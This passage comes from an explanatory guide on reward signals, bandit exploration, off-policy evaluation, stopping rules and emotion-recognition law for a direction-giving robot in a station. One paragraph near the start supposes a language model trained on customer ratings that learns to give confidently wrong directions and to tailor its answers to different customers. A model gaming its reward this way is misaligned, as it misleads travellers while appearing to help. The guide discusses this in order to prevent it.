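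The problem of early ratings does apply to the mall robot, because customers rated it before walking to the shop, just as the chatbot's simulated users gave their ratings before finding out that they had no booking. Fast speech earned the highest ratings in the random encounters. It may have sounded lively and competent, but customers may also have remembered less of what the robot said. Song and colleagues did not report whether anyone found their shop, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the robot guided customers well or only sounded as if it did.

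In the mall study, only the bandit learned from customers' reactions. The robot would have more ways to exploit its reward if an operator also trained the language model that wrote its answers on those reactions. The model could then learn any wording that customers rate highly, including confident directions to a shop that has closed. If the operator also gave the model information about each customer, it could learn to say different things to children, tourists and people on their own.

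## How can an operator choose a reward and check what it teaches?

A station operator who wants a robot to give directions should decide what counts as a good encounter before looking at what the robot can measure. "The traveller reached the right platform or exit without having to ask anyone else" is a better definition than "the traveller was satisfied", which is too vague to check. An observer near the platforms can check the first definition, but it doesn't cover whether the traveller felt rushed or talked down to, so the operator may also want to ask some travellers about that.

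The robot can't learn directly from this outcome, because nobody can follow every traveller to the platform. It needs a signal that is available after nearly every encounter and separates good encounters from bad ones.

### Testing a signal before the robot learns from it

Song and colleagues considered four behavioural signals for their mall robot: closings, turns, people talking over each other, and conflict in the dialogue. After observing some encounters, they kept closings and turns, and set the criteria so that successes and failures would be fairly balanced. Balance helps a robot learn quickly, but a random signal can also be balanced, so the operator needs to know whether the signal is more common after good encounters than after bad ones.

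To find out, the station operator could let the robot pick its behaviour at random for a week or two while staff record where a sample of travellers end up. The table gives invented results for 200 travellers, of whom 150 found the right place.

| Signal | After good encounters | After bad encounters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the robot 6 or 7 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Said goodbye or thank you | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
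| Set off the way the robot had pointed | 88% | 38% | 50 points |

The difference is the multiplier described earlier, the factor by which a signal shrinks the true gap between two arms. If the signal's errors are the same for every arm, a robot that learns from the direction people walk in needs about four times as many encounters as one that sees the true outcome. With ratings it needs 25 times as many, and with goodbyes 625 times. Each difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so goodbyes might be as good as ratings or might even favour the worse arm, and the operator has no reason to trust them yet.

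The walking signal performs best here, but it can miss problems that occur later in the route. For example, an arm that says "go left and follow the signs" may start everyone in the right direction, but half of them may get lost at the next staircase. To catch this, the operator has to compare the signal with the outcome separately for each arm, and 50 bad encounters spread over four arms leave only about a dozen per arm. A short trial can rule out poor signals but can't confirm that a signal is good, so staff should keep checking a small sample of outcomes after learning starts. They could also ask some travellers for a second rating at the platform, to see how much their ratings change after they have tried to follow the directions.

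The robot should also record the signals it isn't learning from, where the operator can justify collecting them. If walking direction is the reward, a fall in ratings may be the earliest sign that something is wrong. The robot should log a missing rating as missing, not as a low score.

### Keeping some encounters random

The mall study's random encounters fell mostly on holidays and its learning runs mostly on weekdays, so the two could not be compared fairly. The station operator can avoid this by randomly assigning each encounter to either the robot's learned choice or a random one. Both conditions then cover the same days and similar crowds.

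Suppose the robot has four options (brief or detailed directions, with or without a map) and picks one at random in a fifth of encounters. After 2,000 encounters, the operator could compare ratings for 1,600 learned choices and 400 random ones, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. However, the random choices would give some travellers a worse option than necessary. In the mall's random encounters, the best option earned high ratings about 16 percentage points more often than the average option. At that difference, a robot that had already learned the best option would lose about three high ratings per hundred customers by choosing at random for a fifth of them.

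The random picks also guarantee every arm a minimum share. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a bandit with *K* arms and a minimum chance *v* for each. It picks uniformly at random with probability *Kv* and otherwise takes the arm that currently looks best. The bandit uses a form of upper confidence bound, but the same approach works with Thompson sampling. With four arms and a minimum of 5%, an arm that Thompson sampling would choose 1% of the time is picked 5.8% of the time (5% + 80% × 1%).

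A stricter version reserves fixed places in the sequence for each arm. This guarantees each arm's minimum share exactly, but the choice of arm in those places is not random. The random version is therefore better for an operator who wants to analyse the data later.

Claure and colleagues studied fairness between people, using a bandit whose arms were two human players in an online game of Tetris. The bandit decided which player got the next blocks. Among 282 participants, the weaker players trusted the system more when each player was guaranteed a third of the turns rather than a quarter, and the researchers saw no drop in the teams' performance. The result is relevant to a robot dividing its attention between two waiting travellers. It doesn't show that travellers would accept a minimum share of slow speech, since a way of speaking isn't owed fairness as a person is. An operator worried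 about fairness to travellers should compare outcomes for older people, tourists and wheelchair users with everyone else's.

### Estimating a policy the robot never ran

The learned encounters are harder to interpret than the random ones because the robot keeps changing how often it uses each arm. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) explains that an arm's average reward is an unbiased estimate of what it would have earned from everyone when the robot chooses it with the same probability throughout the experiment. If that probability changes, the average also depends on which days the robot favoured the arm.

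In an invented example, a robot chooses between two options, one of which is to give brief directions. It meets 1,000 travellers on a quiet day and 1,000 on a busy one. Brief directions do ten points better than the other option on both days, but the robot rarely uses them on the quiet day, when both options work better.

| Day | Directions | Chance | Encounters | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
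|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Brief | 5% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Quiet | Detailed | 95% | 950 | 475 | 1.05 | 500 |
| Busy | Brief | 50% | 500 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Busy | Detailed | 50% | 500 | 150 | 2 | 300 |

The plain success rates are 42% for brief directions (230 out of 550) and 43% for detailed ones (625 out of 1,450), so detailed directions look slightly better even though they are worse. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each encounter by the chance its arm had of being chosen at the time. An encounter counts twenty times if its arm had a 5% chance and twice if it had a 50% chance. The first gets more weight because it also represents nineteen similar travellers who got something else. For each arm, dividing the total weighted successes by all 2,000 travellers gives the correct rates of 50% for brief directions and 40% for detailed ones.

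The same log can be used to estimate a policy that nobody has tried. If the robot had given detailed directions on the quiet day and brief ones on the busy day, it would have had about 500 + 400 successes, or 45%. (If the new policy also chooses at random, the weight is the arm's chance under the new policy divided by its chance under the old one.)

Rare arms make these estimates unstable. In the example, 60% of the estimate for brief directions comes from 50 people on the quiet day. One more success among them would raise the estimate by a full percentage point, compared with a tenth of a point for one more success on the busy day. The estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 2,000 reduces this to about 7, because it allows for luck in how many people got the rare arm. With an even split on both days, the margin would have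 been about 3. If the chance on the quiet day had been 0.5%, the estimate would have depended on about five people, each counting 200 times. If it had been zero, the log would have no data about brief directions on quiet days. The minimum share of 5% prevents both problems and ensures that no encounter counts more than 20 times.

The robot has to record each arm's chance of being chosen at the time of each encounter, because the chances change after every encounter. An arm's overall share of encounters can't replace them. In the example, brief directions made up 27.5% of all encounters, and weighting each one by 1/0.275 gives the same misleading 42% as before. Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the chances, but the robot can estimate them by repeating the random draw 10,000 times in the background and counting how often each arm wins. This estimates a 5% chance to within about half a percentage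 point.

Song and colleagues logged the parameters of each arm's Beta distribution, so someone could later calculate the robot's chance of choosing each arm. For future work, they suggest off-policy evaluation, which uses these chances to reweight the logged outcomes. Reweighting would not raise the estimates for the two arms that never led to a closing while the robot was learning, because zero successes remain zero under any weights. It also cannot show how a holiday crowd would react if the robot met only weekday crowds.

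Qin and Russo propose making the correction during learning. Their deconfounded Thompson sampling estimates how each arm does in each kind of circumstance, then judges the arms by their expected performance over the usual mix of circumstances. They simulated a week with 100 users a day, in which the day affected the rewards. Ordinary Thompson sampling did badly at finding an arm to use in later weeks. The corrected version did about as well as giving every arm equal turns, and served users better during that week. Correcting an upper confidence bound method, the type used by the museum guide Lindsey, didn't work. These results come from simulations of a hypothetical app, and the method needs a reasonable model of how circumstances affect rewards. A station's operator can at least easily find out the usual mix of days and hours.

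### Old data and different crowds

A station changes. A new exit opens, or the holiday season brings more tourists. Song and colleagues give a formula for discounting old data, with a number λ just below 1:

*a* ← λ*a* + *r*,  *b* ← λ*b* + (1 − *r*)

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With λ = 0.99, an arm's record never counts for more than about 100 encounters, so the robot can change its mind. It also never becomes sure of anything. Between an arm that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time, it would go on picking the worse one in roughly one encounter in ten, however long it ran.

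Discounting old encounters works well for lasting changes but poorly for cycles. For example, a robot that remembers about a day of encounters starts every Monday with what it learned from Sunday's crowd. If the robot discounts only the record of the arm it has just used, the old failures of an arm it has stopped using also never fade. The minimum share at least gives that arm new encounters.

For cycles, it makes more sense to let the policy depend on context, as Song and colleagues also recommend, but this requires a lot of data. Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 390 encounters per arm, so four arms need about 1,560, or 16 days at a hundred encounters a day. If the robot learns separately for crowded and uncrowded moments, for groups and people on their own, and for weekdays and weekends, it has eight contexts to learn and needs about four months, or longer if some contexts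 are rare. A model that shares information between contexts needs less data, but only if its assumptions are right. The station operator could start with one distinction, whether it is rush hour, which the robot can get from a clock.

### What the robot may try, and when it should stop

Song and colleagues tried all six ways of speaking on their robot before using it with the public, and agreed that they were natural and safe. That is a sensible minimum, but researchers are not typical travellers, so a pilot in a station should include people who are hard of hearing or don't speak the language well. Every arm should give correct directions and mention the step-free route to anyone who needs it, and none should plead for a good rating. A minimum share keeps every arm in use indefinitely, so the operator shouldn't include any arm that would be unacceptable to use with one traveller in twenty.

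Travellers should also be able to interrupt and ask for a shorter or slower answer. This makes the data messier, because they no longer hear quite what the robot originally chose, but keeping the data clean isn't worth making someone miss a train. The log should record both the original choice and the change.

A stopping rule needs a measure that the robot isn't trying to increase, and the operator should set the threshold in advance. Suppose a quarter of travellers normally go the wrong way, staff observe 100 of them each week, and the robot returns to a fixed way of giving directions if 35 or more go the wrong way. If the true rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs in fewer than 2% of weeks, but at least one is more likely than not over a year. If the true rate rises to 35%, the rule has only about a 50% chance of detecting the change in any one week, and about an 80% chance within two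 weeks. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

When the alarm goes off, the random group can also help identify the cause. If travellers go wrong more often in both groups, the cause is probably something like a closed staircase. If the increase is only in the learned encounters, the reward is more likely to be the cause.

### Consent and the law on reading faces

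Besides accuracy, the choice of signal affects the operator's legal obligations, which are much heavier for a camera that reads faces than for a tablet.

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as data from their faces. A robot that scores smiles to judge whether travellers are satisfied, or detects irritation in their voices, very probably fits this definition. A robot that only searches a transcript for "thank you" probably doesn't.

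Article 5 of the Act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and education, with limited exceptions. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, left it unchanged. A robot rewarded when a child looked happy, as the language tutor was, would probably now be illegal in an EU school.

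Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban doesn't cover systems that read shop customers' emotions, but that businesses need safeguards to keep these systems from reading staff emotions too. This is a practical problem in a station, where cleaners and ticket inspectors will walk past the robot all day.

Emotion recognition that is not banned counts as high-risk. The amendments postponed the main duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They did not postpone the Article 50 duty to tell people about emotion recognition, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to do so. People, including children, must know by the time the system first reads them. The duty applies whether the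 software works live or on recordings afterwards. For a system that sorts visitors by age, one of the Commission's examples is a notice at every entrance to an exhibition room.

This is awkward for a robot that detects people by camera before greeting them. If it starts scoring their faces immediately, a spoken notice in the greeting comes too late. The operator would have to put signs where people will see them before coming within camera range, or delay the analysis until the robot has given the notice.

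A notice doesn't make the system lawful, because the operator must separately comply with data protection law, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) also points out. That law requires the operator to disclose why it reads emotions, which the AI Act doesn't require the notice to state. The mall study, which had ethical approval, let people opt out of the video data. This is a weaker safeguard than asking first, because it only protects people who realise that a camera has filmed them.

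In Japan, where that study took place, two ministries issued guidance for businesses on using camera images (METI, *Guidebook for Utilization of Camera Images Ver. 3.0 Formulated*, 2022). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' summary of the revision, *カメラ画像利活用ガイドブック改訂の概要*, calls for particular care when software infers people's inner thoughts from images. It classes stations as semi-public spaces that people may be unable to avoid, and says businesses should check that they can reasonably explain the purpose, necessity and method of the filming.

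JIPDEC (2023), a Japanese foundation that works on the use of data, says that filming identifiable faces legally counts as acquiring personal information, even if the business promptly destroys the images and the data extracted from them. The six commercial uses it lists as covered by the guidebook include estimating age and sex and tracking movements, but not reading emotions. This omission doesn't mean the guidebook advises against reading emotions, but it leaves the operator with less guidance.

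The best way to measure whether travellers reached the platform is to follow them by camera from the robot, but this reduces their privacy. According to the ministry's summary, tracking someone over a wider area or a longer time reveals more about them. A staff member can instead watch a sample of people, or ask them at the platform, and collect enough data for validation without recording everyone's movements.

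A tablet rating avoids most of these difficulties. Travellers choose to give an opinion, can see what they are sharing, and can refuse by walking on. The rules on emotion recognition don't apply to the score because no software infers feelings from their faces or voices. If a tablet provides nearly as good a reward, the operator will find it hard to justify having the robot analyse faces.

The score can still become personal data if the robot stores it alongside video of the person who gave it. Validation requires matching scores to video only for a sample of travellers, and the operator can ask them for permission. For everyone else, the log needs only the score, the time, the arm chosen and the probability of choosing it.
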